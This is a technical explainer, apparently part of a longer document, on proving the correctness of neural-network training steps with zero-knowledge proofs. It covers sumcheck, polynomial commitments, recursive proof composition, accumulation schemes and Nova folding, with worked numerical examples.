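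The protocol starts with a claim about the outputs at a random point. One sumcheck turns it into two claims about layer 1, because the equation uses two values from that layer. As Yaluhin explains, the verifier then multiplies the two values by random numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and adds them, and the next sumcheck proves only this sum. Otherwise the number of claims would double at every layer and exceed a million after 20 layers. If either value is wrong, the sum is wrong too, except with probability $1/|\mathbb{F}|$. After $d$ layers, only claims about the inputs remain.

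The intermediate values need no commitments, because each claim about them becomes a claim about the layer below. The proof size and the soundness error both grow with the number of layers times the logarithm of the circuit's size. For matrix multiplication, according to Yaluhin, the prover takes less than ten times as long as a C++ program that only evaluates the circuit. For neural networks, the prover uses the matrix sumcheck for each matrix product instead of the gate-by-gate equation, and chains the claims from layer to layer in the same way.

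### The forward pass, backward pass and update

In a training step, the *forward pass* computes the model's predictions, the *backward pass* computes the gradients, and the update changes the parameters. For layer $\ell$ of a fully connected network, let $A_{\ell-1}$ be the matrix of inputs, with one row per example, $W_\ell$ the weights, and $Z_\ell$ the outputs before the activation function. The activation function here is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Let $G^W_\ell$, $G^Z_\ell$ and $G^A_\ell$ be the gradients of the batch's total loss with respect to $W_\ell$, $Z_\ell$ and $A_\ell$.

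| Part of the step | What the prover has to prove |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | $Z_\ell = A_{\ell-1}W_\ell$ and $A_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(Z_\ell)$ |
| Backward pass | $G^W_\ell = A_{\ell-1}^{\top}G^Z_\ell$ and $G^A_{\ell-1} = G^Z_\ell W_\ell^{\top}$; $G^Z_\ell$ equals $G^A_\ell$ where $Z_\ell$ is positive and 0 elsewhere |
| Update | $W'_\ell = W_\ell - \frac{\eta}{B}\,G^W_\ell$ |

The one-weight toy run has the same three parts, without ReLU: the prediction is its forward pass and the gradient its backward pass.

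Each layer involves three matrix products, except the first, which needs only two because training doesn't require a gradient with respect to the input data. A network with eight layers therefore has 23 products. The transposes ($\top$) need no separate proof, since transposing a matrix only swaps the row and column variables in its extension. Convolutional layers have their own versions of sumcheck.

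The proof runs in the opposite direction to the training. It starts with the new parameters at a random point $r$, where the update rule becomes

$$\tilde W'_\ell(r) = \tilde W_\ell(r) - \frac{\eta}{B}\,\tilde G^W_\ell(r)$$

This equation contains no products of private values, so it needs no sumcheck. The matrix sumcheck reduces the claim about $\tilde G^W_\ell(r)$ to claims about the layer's inputs and $G^Z_\ell$. The prover follows the gradients through the later layers to the loss, where the gradient for squared error is the prediction minus the correct answer. It then follows the forward pass from the last layer back to the training data.

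Many matrices appear more than once. The weights $W_\ell$ are used in the forward pass, the gradient for the previous layer, and the update, so this leaves three claims about $\tilde W_\ell$, each at a different point. The prover can merge them into one with random multipliers and another sumcheck.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* presents a GKR-style proof of this kind for each of Kaizen's training steps. Sun and colleagues' prover instead breaks the chain at every activation function, so it must commit to more data.

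### Rounding and ReLU

Addition and multiplication fit directly into sumcheck, but rounding and ReLU do not. For rounding, the prover supplies a quotient and a remainder, as in the earlier fixed-point example, and must prove that they add up to the right number and that both lie in the permitted ranges. Without the range check, the prover could write 24,576 as 256 × 50 + 11,776 and continue with 50 instead of 96.

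One way to prove that a number lies in a range is bit decomposition. The prover commits to the number's bits and proves that, weighted by powers of two, they sum to the number. The prover must also show that each committed value $\beta_i$ is 0 or 1, which means proving $\beta_i(\beta_i-1) = 0$. Nonzero values of this expression could cancel in a plain sum, so the prover runs sumcheck on a sum with random weights from the verifier.

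ReLU also uses the bits. The sign bit $\sigma$ is 1 for a negative number and 0 otherwise, so ReLU multiplies the rounded number by $1-\sigma$. The backward pass multiplies the rounded gradient by the same $1-\sigma$.

The prover must also commit to these bits. Sun and colleagues decompose both the input to each ReLU and the gradient that returns to it. If each value has 32 bits before rounding, one activation requires 64 committed bits. For a batch of 16, a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 8,192 activations and requires 524,288 committed bits, twice its number of weights.

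A *lookup argument* can replace bit decomposition by proving that every value in a list appears in a public table, such as the numbers from 0 to 255. The prover commits to each remainder as a single value instead of eight bits, and also commits to a count of how often each table entry occurs in the list. Larger ranges need larger tables or several lookups per value.

### The claims that remain

At the end of the two-variable example, the verifier needed $\tilde w(2,3)$ and $\tilde a(2,3)$. When the weights and inputs are private, the verifier cannot compute these values from the tables. If it accepted the prover's values without checking them, a dishonest prover could supply any two numbers with the required product.

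The polynomial commitments settle these claims. The prover commits to the polynomials before the verifier picks any random points, or before the prover computes the corresponding hashes under the Fiat–Shamir transform. Once sumcheck has fixed a point, the prover states the value there and gives an *opening proof* that it agrees with the commitment. For a full training step, the remaining claims concern four groups of polynomials:

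- the old parameters, in the commitment $C_i$ from the incoming state;
- the new parameters, in the commitment $C_{i+1}$;
- the batch, which the prover also has to link to the dataset commitment $c_D$;
- the quotients, remainders, bits or lookup counts for rounding and ReLU.

Training with momentum or AdamW adds claims about the old and new optimizer memory. In a GKR-style proof, the prover generally doesn't commit to the activations and gradients between layers, which appear only in the sumcheck messages. The proof of the step therefore consists of the sumcheck messages, the commitments, the stated values and the opening proofs.

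### Time spent on commitments

Because sumcheck makes proving the arithmetic so much faster, committing to the data can take most of the remaining time. Kaizen uses Orion, a proof system with a hash-based polynomial commitment. *Orion's Ascent*, by Hirner, Krieger and colleagues, describes hardware built to speed up Orion and reports how Kaizen's proving time is divided for two image-recognition networks, LeNet and the larger AlexNet.

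| Network | Batch size | Committing (seconds) | Whole proof (seconds) | Share spent committing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 4 | 70.0 | 112.4 | 62% |
| LeNet | 8 | 93.5 | 141.8 | 66% |
| LeNet | 16 | 106.6 | 193.4 | 55% |
| AlexNet | 4 | 94.7 | 262.9 | 36% |
| AlexNet | 8 | 139.7 | 332.6 | 42% |
| AlexNet | 16 | 233.7 | 474.4 | 49% |

For LeNet, committing takes more than half the proving time at every batch size. For AlexNet the share is lower, but it rises with the batch size to almost half. Even if committing took no time, the AlexNet proof for a batch of 16 would still take about 241 seconds, which limits the gain from a better commitment scheme.

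Other systems have a different balance. *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)* (Dao, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jolt, which proves the execution of ordinary programs, spends 65–70% of its proving time on sumcheck for long computations. Measuring both parts first would help a builder decide which to improve.

Orion's prover arranges the polynomial's coefficients in a matrix, encodes each row with an error-correcting code, and hashes the columns into a Merkle tree, whose root is the commitment. To open it, the prover sends a combination of the rows, and the verifier compares it with randomly chosen columns. The code spreads any inconsistency over many columns, so a small sample is likely to reveal it. For a polynomial with $2^{24}$ coefficients, enough for 10 million parameters, Hirner and colleagues measured about 13.8 seconds for one commitment in software on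 a server processor. Encoding the rows took 10.1 of those seconds, and hashing the columns took 2.7.

The main pairing-based scheme, KZG, uses elliptic curves. A setup procedure publishes powers of a secret number $s$ in a form that hides $s$, and the prover uses them to compute a commitment to the value of the polynomial $\phi$ at $s$. An opening proof shows that $\phi(a) = y$, which holds exactly when $x - a$ divides $\phi(x) - y$. The prover commits to the quotient, and the verifier checks the division at $s$ with a *pairing*, an operation that can test products of hidden values. In this one-variable form, the commitment and the opening proof are each a single curve element. But Hirner and colleagues describe the prover as very slow. Also, anyone who kept $s$ could open commitments to false values.

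Discrete-log schemes need no such secret. In a Pedersen commitment, the prover raises a different public group element to the power of each entry, then multiplies the results together with a random factor that hides the entries. Sun and colleagues use Hyrax, a variant whose commitments grow with the square root of the number of entries. For $2^{24}$ parameters, a commitment contains 4,096 group elements, or about 130 kB at 32 bytes each, far more than the few hundred bytes suitable for the state passed between steps.

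| Type | Example | Size of commitment | Secret setup | Combines without a new commitment | Resists quantum attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash-based | Orion | One hash | No | No | Yes |
| Pairing-based | KZG | One group element | Yes | Yes | No |
| Discrete-log | Hyrax | Grows with the square root of the data | No | Yes | No |

Pedersen and KZG commitments are *homomorphic*, so anyone can combine commitments to two polynomials into a commitment to their sum. In a training step, a prover who has committed to the old parameters and to the rounded change can therefore compute the commitment to the new parameters with little extra computation. Merkle roots are not homomorphic, so an Orion prover has to encode and hash all the new parameters. Discrete-log schemes also suit bit decomposition, because each bit is used as an exponent of 0 or 1, so including it in the commitment takes at most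 one group multiplication.

For a single step, a hash-based scheme is attractive if proving speed and resistance to quantum attacks matter most. Homomorphic commitments matter more in a run of many steps because they make it easier to merge claims from different steps. Opening proofs also add more work if the prover has to check them inside the next step's circuit, where a hash-based scheme requires many hash computations.

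## Linking steps by checking each proof inside the next

A proof of one training step shows that the new parameters follow from the old ones, but not where the old ones came from. In *full recursion*, the circuit for each step also runs the SNARK verifier on the proof of the previous step. The proof of step 10,000 therefore also covers step 9,999 and, through it, every earlier step.

### The recursive circuit

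Chiesa, Ojha and Spooner (2019), in *Fractal*, give a circuit $R$ that does this. Adapted to training, its public input is a verification key $vk$, the step count $i$ and the state $z_i$. Its witness is the previous state $z_{i-1}$, the private input $w_{i-1}$ (such as the batch) and the previous proof $\pi_{i-1}$. $R$ accepts if:

1. $z_i = F(z_{i-1}, w_{i-1})$;
2. when $i = 1$, $z_0$ is a permitted starting state;
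3. when $i > 1$, the SNARK verifier accepts $\pi_{i-1}$ for the public input $(vk,\, i-1,\, z_{i-1})$.

The trainer computes $z_i$ by ordinary training, runs the SNARK prover on $R$ to get $\pi_i$, and deletes $\pi_{i-1}$.

Chiesa and colleagues' circuit omits the second check, that $C_0$ equals $c_0$ in the first step, because they prove only that some starting state exists. In training, the circuit has to make this check because the final verifier never receives $z_0$.

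The third check replaces the 9,999 comparisons between neighbouring proofs. The circuit uses its own values to build the public input for the old proof, so the old proof has to end in exactly the state from which $F$ starts.

The key $vk$ is an input to $R$ because key generation computes it from $R$, so $R$ cannot contain it. A dishonest prover might supply the key of another circuit that accepts anything. But $R$ checks the old proof with the same key that is in its own public input, so the false key would still be there at the last step, where the verifier compares it with the real one.

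### What the last proof asserts

If the verifier accepts $\pi_i$, then by knowledge soundness an extractor can recover from the prover a witness for $R$, consisting of $z_{i-1}$, $w_{i-1}$ and $\pi_{i-1}$. If $i = 1$, the witness shows that one application of $F$ leads from a permitted starting state to $z_1$.

If $i > 1$, the third check guarantees that $\pi_{i-1}$ also passes. The prover and the extractor together form an efficient algorithm that produces $\pi_{i-1}$, so another extractor can recover the witness behind that proof, and so on down to step 1. This recovers all the private inputs $w_0, \dots, w_{i-1}$ that lead from a permitted $z_0$ to $z_i$. Each extractor may run longer than the one before it, which in theory limits how many steps this argument can cover.

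### Recursion overhead

$R$ has $|F| + |V|$ constraints, where $V$ is the SNARK verifier written as a circuit. The *recursion overhead* is the extra proving work per step spent on linking proofs rather than on training arithmetic, and here it consists of proving $V$. The proof that $V$ checks is about $R$, which itself contains $V$. If $R$ has room for $N$ constraints, and checking a proof about $N$ constraints takes $V(N)$ of them, full recursion is possible only if

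$$|F| + V(N) \le N$$

If the verifier's circuit were always twice the size of the circuit it checks, no $N$ would satisfy this. Using a larger circuit at each step would not help either, because the tenth step's circuit would be 1,023 times the size of $F$.

ZKProof's *recursive proof composition* (2023), a set of slides from a zero-knowledge standards initiative, gives an example in which the verifier barely fits in the circuit. The circuits are tables with several values in each row. Verifying a proof about 4,096 rows takes 3,849 rows, so a circuit of that size can verify proofs about itself but has only 247 rows left for $F$. The verifier hardly grows with the circuit, taking 4,028 rows for a proof about 16,384, so a circuit of 8,192 rows has more than 4,100 left.

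Chiesa and colleagues' hash-based system needs much larger circuits. Its verifier uses 1.7 million constraints to check a proof about a circuit of 2 million, which leaves 300,000 for $F$. The verifier's work grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the circuit's size, so a training step of 100 million constraints would need a verifier of under 3 million, or about 3% of the total.

Linking adds the most relative overhead when training steps are small. Farooqi and colleagues' circuit for a two-parameter model has about 60 constraints, while even a compact verifier has 40,000, more than 600 times as many. A trainer can reduce the overhead by putting 1,000 training steps into each application of $F$, which then uses 60,000 constraints for training and 40,000 for linking. However, the proof can then stop only at multiples of 1,000 steps.

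*Scalable Zero Knowledge via Cycles of Elliptic Curves*, by Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, presented the first practical implementation of full recursion in 2014. Its $F$ executed one instruction of a simple 32-bit processor. Proving an instruction took 35.5 seconds on one thread of a desktop computer, about 700 times as long as in the non-recursive system used for comparison. But however long the program ran, the proof was 374 bytes and memory stayed near 1 GB, whereas the non-recursive system needed 3.1 MB of memory per instruction, or 31 GB for 10,000 instructions.

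### Why verifiers make large circuits

A SNARK verifier that runs in milliseconds on a processor can still need a huge circuit. In hash-based systems, the main reason is hashing. In the proving library Plonky3, recursive proofs cover the Fiat–Shamir challenges, commitments, Merkle paths and polynomial evaluations at each level, according to its documentation page *Soundness and Security*. Suppose a verifier checks 100 Merkle paths with 20 levels each, which takes 2,000 hashes. According to Chiesa and colleagues, a standard hash function such as SHA takes over 20,000 constraints, so these hashes would take over 40 million. Ben-Sasson and colleagues designed a hash for the finite field they use that takes at most 300 gates, which would reduce the total to at most 600,000 gates. Chiesa and colleagues also use a hash designed for circuits, but hashing still accounts for most of their 1.7 million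 constraints.

Pairing-based verifiers hash very little, but each pairing is a long computation on elliptic curves. Chiesa and colleagues put such a verifier at about 40,000 constraints. Kothapalli and colleagues report that Nova's overhead of about 20,000 constraints is more than ten times lower, which implies a figure over 200,000. Even the 40,000 figure assumes that the circuit works in the same field as the verifier, which is normally impossible.

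An elliptic curve is a set of points with coordinates in a field $\mathbb{F}_q$ and a rule for adding two points. If the curve has $r$ points, with $r$ prime, the result of multiplying a point by a number depends only on that number modulo $r$. The committed values, and therefore the circuit, use arithmetic modulo $r$. The verifier adds points, so it uses arithmetic modulo $q$. On a curve with pairings, $q$ and $r$ cannot be equal, because $r$ must divide $q^k - 1$ for some small $k$, and this is impossible when $q = r$.

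A circuit can imitate arithmetic modulo a prime other than its own, but only by splitting numbers into bits. The best method known to Bowe, Grigg and Hopwood (2019, *Halo*) takes at least one constraint for each bit of the unreduced product. Multiplying two 255-bit numbers therefore takes about 510 constraints instead of one, and a verifier of 40,000 constraints would grow to about 20 million.

### Cycles of elliptic curves

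Ben-Sasson and colleagues avoid the mismatch by using two curves, each with as many points as the other's field has elements. For example, the curve $y^2 = x^3 + 2x + 1$ modulo 5 has 7 points (including the "point at infinity", which acts as zero), and $y^2 = x^3 + x + 1$ modulo 7 has 5. Proofs on the first curve are about circuits modulo 7 and are checked with arithmetic modulo 5, while the second curve swaps the two moduli. Each curve's circuits can therefore verify the other curve's proofs without simulating another field's arithmetic.

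The prover alternates between the curves. A circuit on one curve runs the training step $F$ and verifies the latest proof from the other curve. A circuit on the other curve then verifies the resulting proof, producing a new proof that the next training step can check. Each training step thus takes two proofs, but only the first includes $F$.

Cycles in which both curves have pairings are rare. Ben-Sasson and colleagues used about 610,000 core-hours to find one, which has 298-bit primes and gives only 80 bits of security (an attack takes about $2^{80}$ operations). According to Chiesa and colleagues, the only known family that could reach the usual 128 bits needs primes of roughly 800 bits, while 256 bits would be enough on other pairing curves. Multiplying 800-bit numbers takes roughly ten times as long as multiplying 256-bit numbers.

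Cycles of curves without pairings are easy to find, and Bowe and colleagues use one with 255-bit primes. Short proofs on these curves need no secret setup, but they take a long time to verify. Checking one polynomial opening takes a number of group multiplications proportional to the polynomial's length, which is far too many for a circuit that must repeat the check at every step.

### Halo's postponed check

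Halo, by Bowe and colleagues, postpones the slow part of each check until the end of the run. For a polynomial with $d$ coefficients, the opening proof has about $\log_2 d$ rounds, each with a random challenge $\xi_j$. Most of the verifier's work is proportional to the number of rounds, but the verifier would also have to recompute one group element $U$ from $d$ public group elements. For 10 million parameters, $d$ is $2^{24}$, so this would take about 16.8 million group multiplications.

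$U$ is itself a commitment to a polynomial with a very simple form. With four coefficients and challenges $\xi_1 = 2$ and $\xi_2 = 3$, it is

$$h(X) = (1 + 3X)(1 + 2X^2) = 1 + 3X + 2X^2 + 6X^3$$

Evaluating this polynomial at $X = 2$ only requires multiplying its two factors, $7 \times 9 = 63$. A polynomial in this form with $2^{24}$ coefficients has only 24 factors. The circuit can therefore evaluate $h$ at a random point quickly, even though it cannot recompute $U$.

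Suppose an unchecked $U_1$ remains from earlier steps and the latest proof adds $U_2$. The circuit combines them as $C = U_1 + \alpha U_2$, where $\alpha$ is a random value from a hash. Another hash supplies a random point $z$, and the prover gives an opening proof that the committed polynomial has the value $h_1(z) + \alpha h_2(z)$ there. That proof has its own slow check, with a new $U$, which is left for the next step. Only one slow check remains at the end, however many steps the run has.

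### Accumulation prover, accumulation verifier and decider

Bowe and colleagues made no formal security claim for Halo. A year later, Bünz, Chiesa and colleagues, in *Recursive Proof Composition from Accumulation Schemes*, defined the general method and proved that it gives IVC. An *accumulation scheme* keeps an *accumulator*, a record of all postponed checks that doesn't grow with the number of steps. It has three algorithms:

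| Algorithm | When it runs | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation prover | Every step, outside the circuit | Merges the latest proof and the old accumulator into a new accumulator |
| Accumulation verifier | Every step, inside the circuit | Checks that the merge is correct |
| Decider | Once, at the end | Carries out the postponed check on the final accumulator |

Completeness means that merging a valid proof into a valid accumulator gives a valid accumulator, and that the accumulation verifier accepts the merge. Soundness means that if the decider accepts the new accumulator and the accumulation verifier accepts the merge, then the old accumulator and the merged proof were both valid, except with negligible probability.

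At each step, the trainer merges $\pi_i$ into the accumulator $\mathrm{acc}_i$ to get $\mathrm{acc}_{i+1}$. The new proof $\pi_{i+1}$ then shows that $z_{i+1} = F(z_i, w_i)$ and that the accumulation verifier accepts this merge. After $T$ steps, the final verifier checks $\pi_T$ with the ordinary SNARK verifier and $\mathrm{acc}_T$ with the decider. If both pass, soundness implies that $\pi_{T-1}$ and $\mathrm{acc}_{T-1}$ were valid, and the same argument applies to each earlier step. The accumulated proofs are not fully checked until the decider runs, so a trainer can catch faults earlier by running it at checkpoints.

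Only the accumulation verifier has to fit in the circuit. In Bünz and colleagues' version of Halo's scheme, this verifier performs a number of group multiplications proportional to $\log d$. Without accumulation, checking one opening of a 10-million-parameter polynomial at each of 10,000 steps would take about 168 billion group multiplications. With accumulation, each step takes a small multiple of 24, and the decider performs about 16.8 million once.

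They also give a scheme for KZG commitments that removes pairings from the circuit. A KZG opening proof commits to the quotient $w(x)$ in $\phi(x) - y = (x - a)\,w(x)$. At the secret point $s$, this rearranges to

$$\underbrace{\phi(s) - y + a\,w(s)}_{A} = s\,\underbrace{w(s)}_{B}$$

Every opening claim therefore becomes a pair $(A, B)$ that is valid when $A = sB$. Let $s = 5$. The claim that $1 + 3x$ equals 7 at $x = 2$ gives (15, 3), and the claim that $x^2$ equals 9 at $x = 3$ gives (40, 8). Multiplying the second pair by a random number, here 2, and adding it to the first gives (95, 19), which is also valid. If the prover had claimed 8 instead of 9, the second pair would be (41, 8) and the sum would be (97, 19), which fails. In the real scheme, $A$ and $B$ are curve points that hide these numbers. The circuit only multiplies points by scalars and adds them, the accumulator is two points,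 and the decider uses pairings to check the final pair.

Both schemes still require a complete SNARK for every training step. *Proof-Carrying Data without Succinct Arguments* (Bünz, Chiesa and colleagues, 2020) removed this requirement with *split accumulation*, which divides the accumulator into a short part that the circuit handles and a long part that the prover keeps. The individual proofs therefore no longer have to be short. Folding schemes such as Nova work similarly. *Proof-Carrying Data via Holography Accumulation* (Paslis, Ràfols and Zacharakis, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which folding makes recursion efficient but provers have to store, and sometimes transmit, a large private state.

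### KZH and smaller accumulators

*KZH-Fold* (Kadianakis, Zapico and colleagues, 2025) shrinks that private state. Its polynomial commitment, KZH, arranges the data in a square matrix, so an opening uses operations on vectors as long as one side of the matrix. For a step of size $n$, the accumulator's size and the decider's work grow with $\sqrt n$. The accumulation verifier needs only three group multiplications, one more than Nova's.

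For $n = 2^{24}$, the long part of the accumulator contains 4,096 group elements and 20,480 field elements, or about 0.8 MB at 32 bytes each. An accumulator that grows in proportion to $n$ would take over 500 MB. A three-dimensional version reduces the size further but adds one group multiplication to the circuit. In a benchmark that proved 2,000 Poseidon hashes, Kadianakis and colleagues report that, compared with Nova, there was 2,000 times less data to transmit and the decider was 50 times as fast, but proving took three times as long.

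A single company that trains and proves on its own machines may gain little from this, because the accumulator rarely has to leave those machines. The saving matters more when several organisations take turns training a model, because each must receive the accumulator and run the decider before continuing. KZH also needs pairings and a setup that uses a secret, although one setup works for all circuits and later participants can add their own randomness to it.

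### Choosing a method

| Method | Work in the circuit per step | Final check | Assumptions | Suitable training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recursion, pairings | A few pairings | Milliseconds | Pairings; secret setup for each circuit | Large steps, with many verifiers who need a tiny proof |
| Full recursion, hashes | Many hashes | Milliseconds | A secure hash function | Very large steps, where the proof must resist quantum attacks |
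| Accumulation, Halo | Group multiplications, growing with $\log n$ | Proportional to $n$ | Discrete logarithms; no secret setup | Large steps that move between machines, with few final checks |
| Accumulation, KZH | Three group multiplications | Pairings, growing with $\sqrt n$ | Pairings; reusable secret setup | Training shared among organisations, or frequent checks |
| Folding, Nova | Two group multiplications | Proportional to $n$, before compression | Discrete logarithms; no secret setup | Many small or medium steps on one trainer's machines |

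Every method here except full recursion with pairings also relies on the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The accumulation and folding methods in the table need homomorphic commitments, which quantum computers could break. *Accumulation Without Homomorphism* describes a scheme that needs only hash functions but supports a limited number of accumulation steps, so a trainer could not extend a single chain indefinitely.

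For a training step of 100 million constraints, the overhead is about 0.02% with Nova, 0.04% with the 40,000-constraint pairing verifier and 3% with hashes. At that size, this overhead matters less than the work of producing a complete SNARK at every step, which folding avoids.

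## Folding training steps with Nova

In Kothapalli and colleagues' Nova, the trainer only commits to the witness at each step, then uses a *folding scheme* to merge the claim that this step is correct with a running claim about all earlier steps. A folding scheme turns two claims of the same form into one, which is true only if both original claims were, except with negligible probability. Folding alone does not prove the claims, so the trainer proves the final merged claim with a single SNARK at the end of the run.

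### Training steps as R1CS

Nova describes a computation in a format called R1CS (rank-1 constraint system). All the values in the computation go into one vector $Z = (W, p, 1)$, where $W$ is the private witness and $p$ holds the public inputs and outputs. The final 1 allows constraints to include constants. Three public matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ describe the circuit, and $Z$ satisfies it when

$$(AZ)\circ(BZ) = CZ$$

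where $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each row is one constraint: a weighted sum of the values, times another weighted sum, must equal a third.

The one-weight toy run needs three constraints per step. With error $e$, gradient $g$ and new weight $w'$, they are

$$w\cdot x = e + t, \qquad e\cdot x = g, \qquad (w - \tfrac18 g)\cdot 1 = w'$$

Every step applies the same $F$, so the matrices stay the same throughout the run and only $Z$ changes. Two steps still can't be merged just by adding their vectors, because the sum can violate a constraint that both steps satisfy. In the middle constraint, $e\cdot x = g$, the first step has $(e,x,g) = (-4,2,-8)$ and the second has $(-2,1,-2)$. Both satisfy it, but their sum, $(-6,3,-10)$, does not, because $-6\times 3 = -18$. The product of the sums includes $e_1x_2$ and $e_2x_1$, each equal to −4, which mix values from different steps and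 have no matching terms on the right-hand side.

Plain addition would be unsafe even without this problem, since errors could cancel. A prover who claimed gradients of −7 and −3 would get the same total of −10. The second vector therefore needs a random multiplier $r$, which causes two more mismatches. The second step's own product is multiplied by $r^2$, while its gradient is multiplied only by $r$. The constant 1 at the end of $Z$ also becomes $1+r$.

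### Relaxed R1CS and the cross term

Kothapalli and colleagues repair all three mismatches by adding a number $u$ and an error vector $E$, which has one entry per constraint:

$$(AZ)\circ(BZ) = u\,(CZ) + E, \qquad Z = (W, p, u)$$

This is *relaxed R1CS*. An ordinary training step is the special case $u = 1$, $E = 0$.

To fold two relaxed claims, set $Z = Z_1 + rZ_2$ and $u = u_1 + ru_2$. The left-hand side expands to

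$$AZ_1\circ BZ_1 + r\,(AZ_1\circ BZ_2 + AZ_2\circ BZ_1) + r^2\,AZ_2\circ BZ_2$$

Since both old claims hold, the first product equals $u_1CZ_1 + E_1$ and the last equals $u_2CZ_2 + E_2$. On the other side, $u\,CZ$ expands to

$$u_1CZ_1 + r\,(u_1CZ_2 + u_2CZ_1) + r^2\,u_2CZ_2$$

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves the value that $E$ must have:

$$E = E_1 + rT + r^2E_2, \qquad T = AZ_1\circ BZ_2 + AZ_2\circ BZ_1 - u_1CZ_2 - u_2CZ_1$$

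$T$ is the *cross term*. The toy run's middle constraint is now $e\cdot x = u\cdot g + E$, and its cross term is $-4 - 4 + 2 + 8 = 2$. With $r = 3$, the folded values are $e = -10$, $x = 5$, $g = -14$, $u = 4$ and $E = 3\times 2 = 6$, so both sides of the constraint equal −50.

The folded result has the same form as its input, so the trainer can fold it again. Suppose the toy run makes a second pass over the data. The third step uses the example $(2,6)$ with a weight of 2.25, so the prediction error is −1.5 and the gradient is −3. The new cross term is −1.5, and with $r = 2$ the error entry becomes $6 + 2(-1.5) = 3$.

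| Claim | $e$ | $x$ | $g$ | $u$ | $E$ | $e\cdot x$ | $u\cdot g + E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | −4 | 2 | −8 | 1 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Step 2 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Steps 1–2, $r=3$ | −10 | 5 | −14 | 4 | 6 | −50 | −50 |
| Step 3 | −1.5 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Steps 1–3, $r=2$ | −13 | 9 | −20 | 6 | 3 | −117 | −117 |

Five numbers still describe this constraint after three steps, and five would still be enough after 10,000. These numbers no longer correspond to any actual training step, since no example in the dataset has an input of 9.

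### The protocol with commitments

If the prover could choose $E$ freely, any values would satisfy a relaxed constraint. A gradient of −100 in the second step would pass with $E = 98$. The prover therefore commits to both $W$ and $E$, and the protocol fixes how $E$ changes. The public part of a claim consists of the commitments $\bar W$ and $\bar E$, the number $u$ and the public values $p$. The vectors $W$ and $E$ are now the witness, along with the random factors that hide them in the commitments. One fold takes four moves:

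1. The prover computes $T$ and sends a commitment $\bar T$.
2. The verifier sends a random $r$.
3. Both compute the public part of the folded claim:
$$\bar E = \bar E_1 + r\bar T + r^2\bar E_2, \quad u = u_1 + ru_2, \quad \bar W = \bar W_1 + r\bar W_2, \quad p = p_1 + rp_2$$
4. The prover computes the new witness, $E = E_1 + rT + r^2E_2$ and $W = W_1 + rW_2$, and combines the hiding factors in the same way.

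The third move needs homomorphic commitments. Ignoring the hiding factors, suppose the commitment to $e$ and $g$ is $eP + gQ$, where $P$ and $Q$ are public curve points. The commitments for the first two toy steps are $-4P - 8Q$ and $-2P - 2Q$. Adding three times the second to the first gives $-10P - 14Q$, which is the commitment to the folded values. The verifier can compute this without seeing any of the four private numbers.

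Under the Fiat–Shamir transform, $r$ is a hash of the circuit's key, the two claims and $\bar T$, so the prover has to fix $T$ before learning $r$.

### What happens to a wrong gradient

Suppose the prover claims a gradient of −3 instead of −2 in the second step. After folding, the left-hand side of the constraint is $(-4-2r)(2+r)$ and the right-hand side is $(1+r)(-8-3r) + rT$. The difference between them is

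$$r\,(r + 3 - T)$$

The folded constraint therefore holds only if $r = 0$ or $r = T - 3$. If the prover computes $T$ from the formula, then $T = 3$, and at $r = 3$ the two sides are −50 and −59. To pass at $r = 3$, the prover would have had to commit to $T = 6$ before knowing $r$.

In any constraint, the difference between the two sides is likewise a quadratic in $r$. Its constant term is the error in the running claim, and its $r^2$ coefficient is the error in the latest step. The prover's choice of $T$ affects only the middle coefficient. If either claim is false, at least one constraint gives a nonzero quadratic, which has at most two roots. The folded claim is therefore true with probability at most $2/|\mathbb{F}|$, which is below $10^{-76}$ for the 255-bit fields of Nova's usual curves. Otherwise the folded claim is also false, and its error becomes part of the constant term in the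 next fold, where correct training later in the run cannot repair it.

Knowledge soundness also requires that an extractor can recover both original witnesses by rerunning the prover from the same $\bar T$ with different values of $r$. In the toy run, the folded error is −10 for $r = 3$ and −14 for $r = 5$. It changes by −4 when $r$ increases by 2, so $e_2 = -2$ and $e_1 = -4$. Two runs are enough for $W$, but $E$ takes three because it combines three unknown vectors, $E_1$, $T$ and $E_2$.

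### The augmented circuit

So far the verifier has taken part in every fold. To get IVC, the prover moves the verifier's side of the fold into the next step's circuit. In Nova, each step proves an *augmented circuit* that runs $F$ and also folds the previous step into the running claim. After the first step, the circuit does the following:

1. It checks that the public value in the latest claim is the hash of $i$, $z_0$, $z_i$ and the running claim.
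2. It checks that the latest claim has $u = 1$ and $E = 0$.
3. It computes $r$ and folds the latest claim into the running claim.
4. It computes $z_{i+1} = F(z_i, w_i)$ and outputs the hash of $i+1$, $z_0$, $z_{i+1}$ and the new running claim.

The first check links the steps, because the previous circuit produced that hash and $F$ must start from the hashed state. The second prevents a prover from adding a false step with its own error vector. Without the second check, the gradient of −3 would pass with $E = 1$.

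The circuit outputs a hash, which has a fixed length, because the running claim would grow at every step if the circuit output the claim itself. The claim would become part of the step's public values, and the next fold would have to fit those values into a running claim that already contains values of the same kind.

Folding runs one step behind execution because a circuit cannot fold the claim about its own execution, which exists only after the circuit has run. After step $i$, the prover therefore holds the running claim for steps 1 to $i-1$ and the latest claim for step $i$, each with its witness.

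Most of the linking circuit computes the new commitments. Since the latest claim has $E = 0$, the term $r^2\bar E_2$ disappears, and only two multiplications of a curve point by a number remain, $r\bar T$ and $r\bar W_2$. Together they take 12,362 of the circuit's roughly 20,600 constraints. Imitating another field's arithmetic takes 3,240, and computing $r$ takes 1,431. The total does not depend on the size of $F$, and Kothapalli and colleagues report that it is less than a seventh of Halo's. The documentation for their current software library gives a lower figure, about 10,000 multiplication gates.

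### Proving time, the running witness and the final SNARK

Outside the circuit, the prover spends most of its time on *multi-scalar multiplications* (MSMs). An MSM multiplies each of many curve points by its own number and adds the results, which is how a Pedersen commitment is computed. Nova needs two long MSMs per step, to commit to $W$ and $T$. *HyperNova* (Kothapalli and Setty, 2024) puts the number at about ten for full recursion and accumulation.

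On a 16-core server, folding took about 1 microsecond per constraint for a step of $2^{20}$ (about a million) constraints. Folding 10,000 such steps would take just under three hours.

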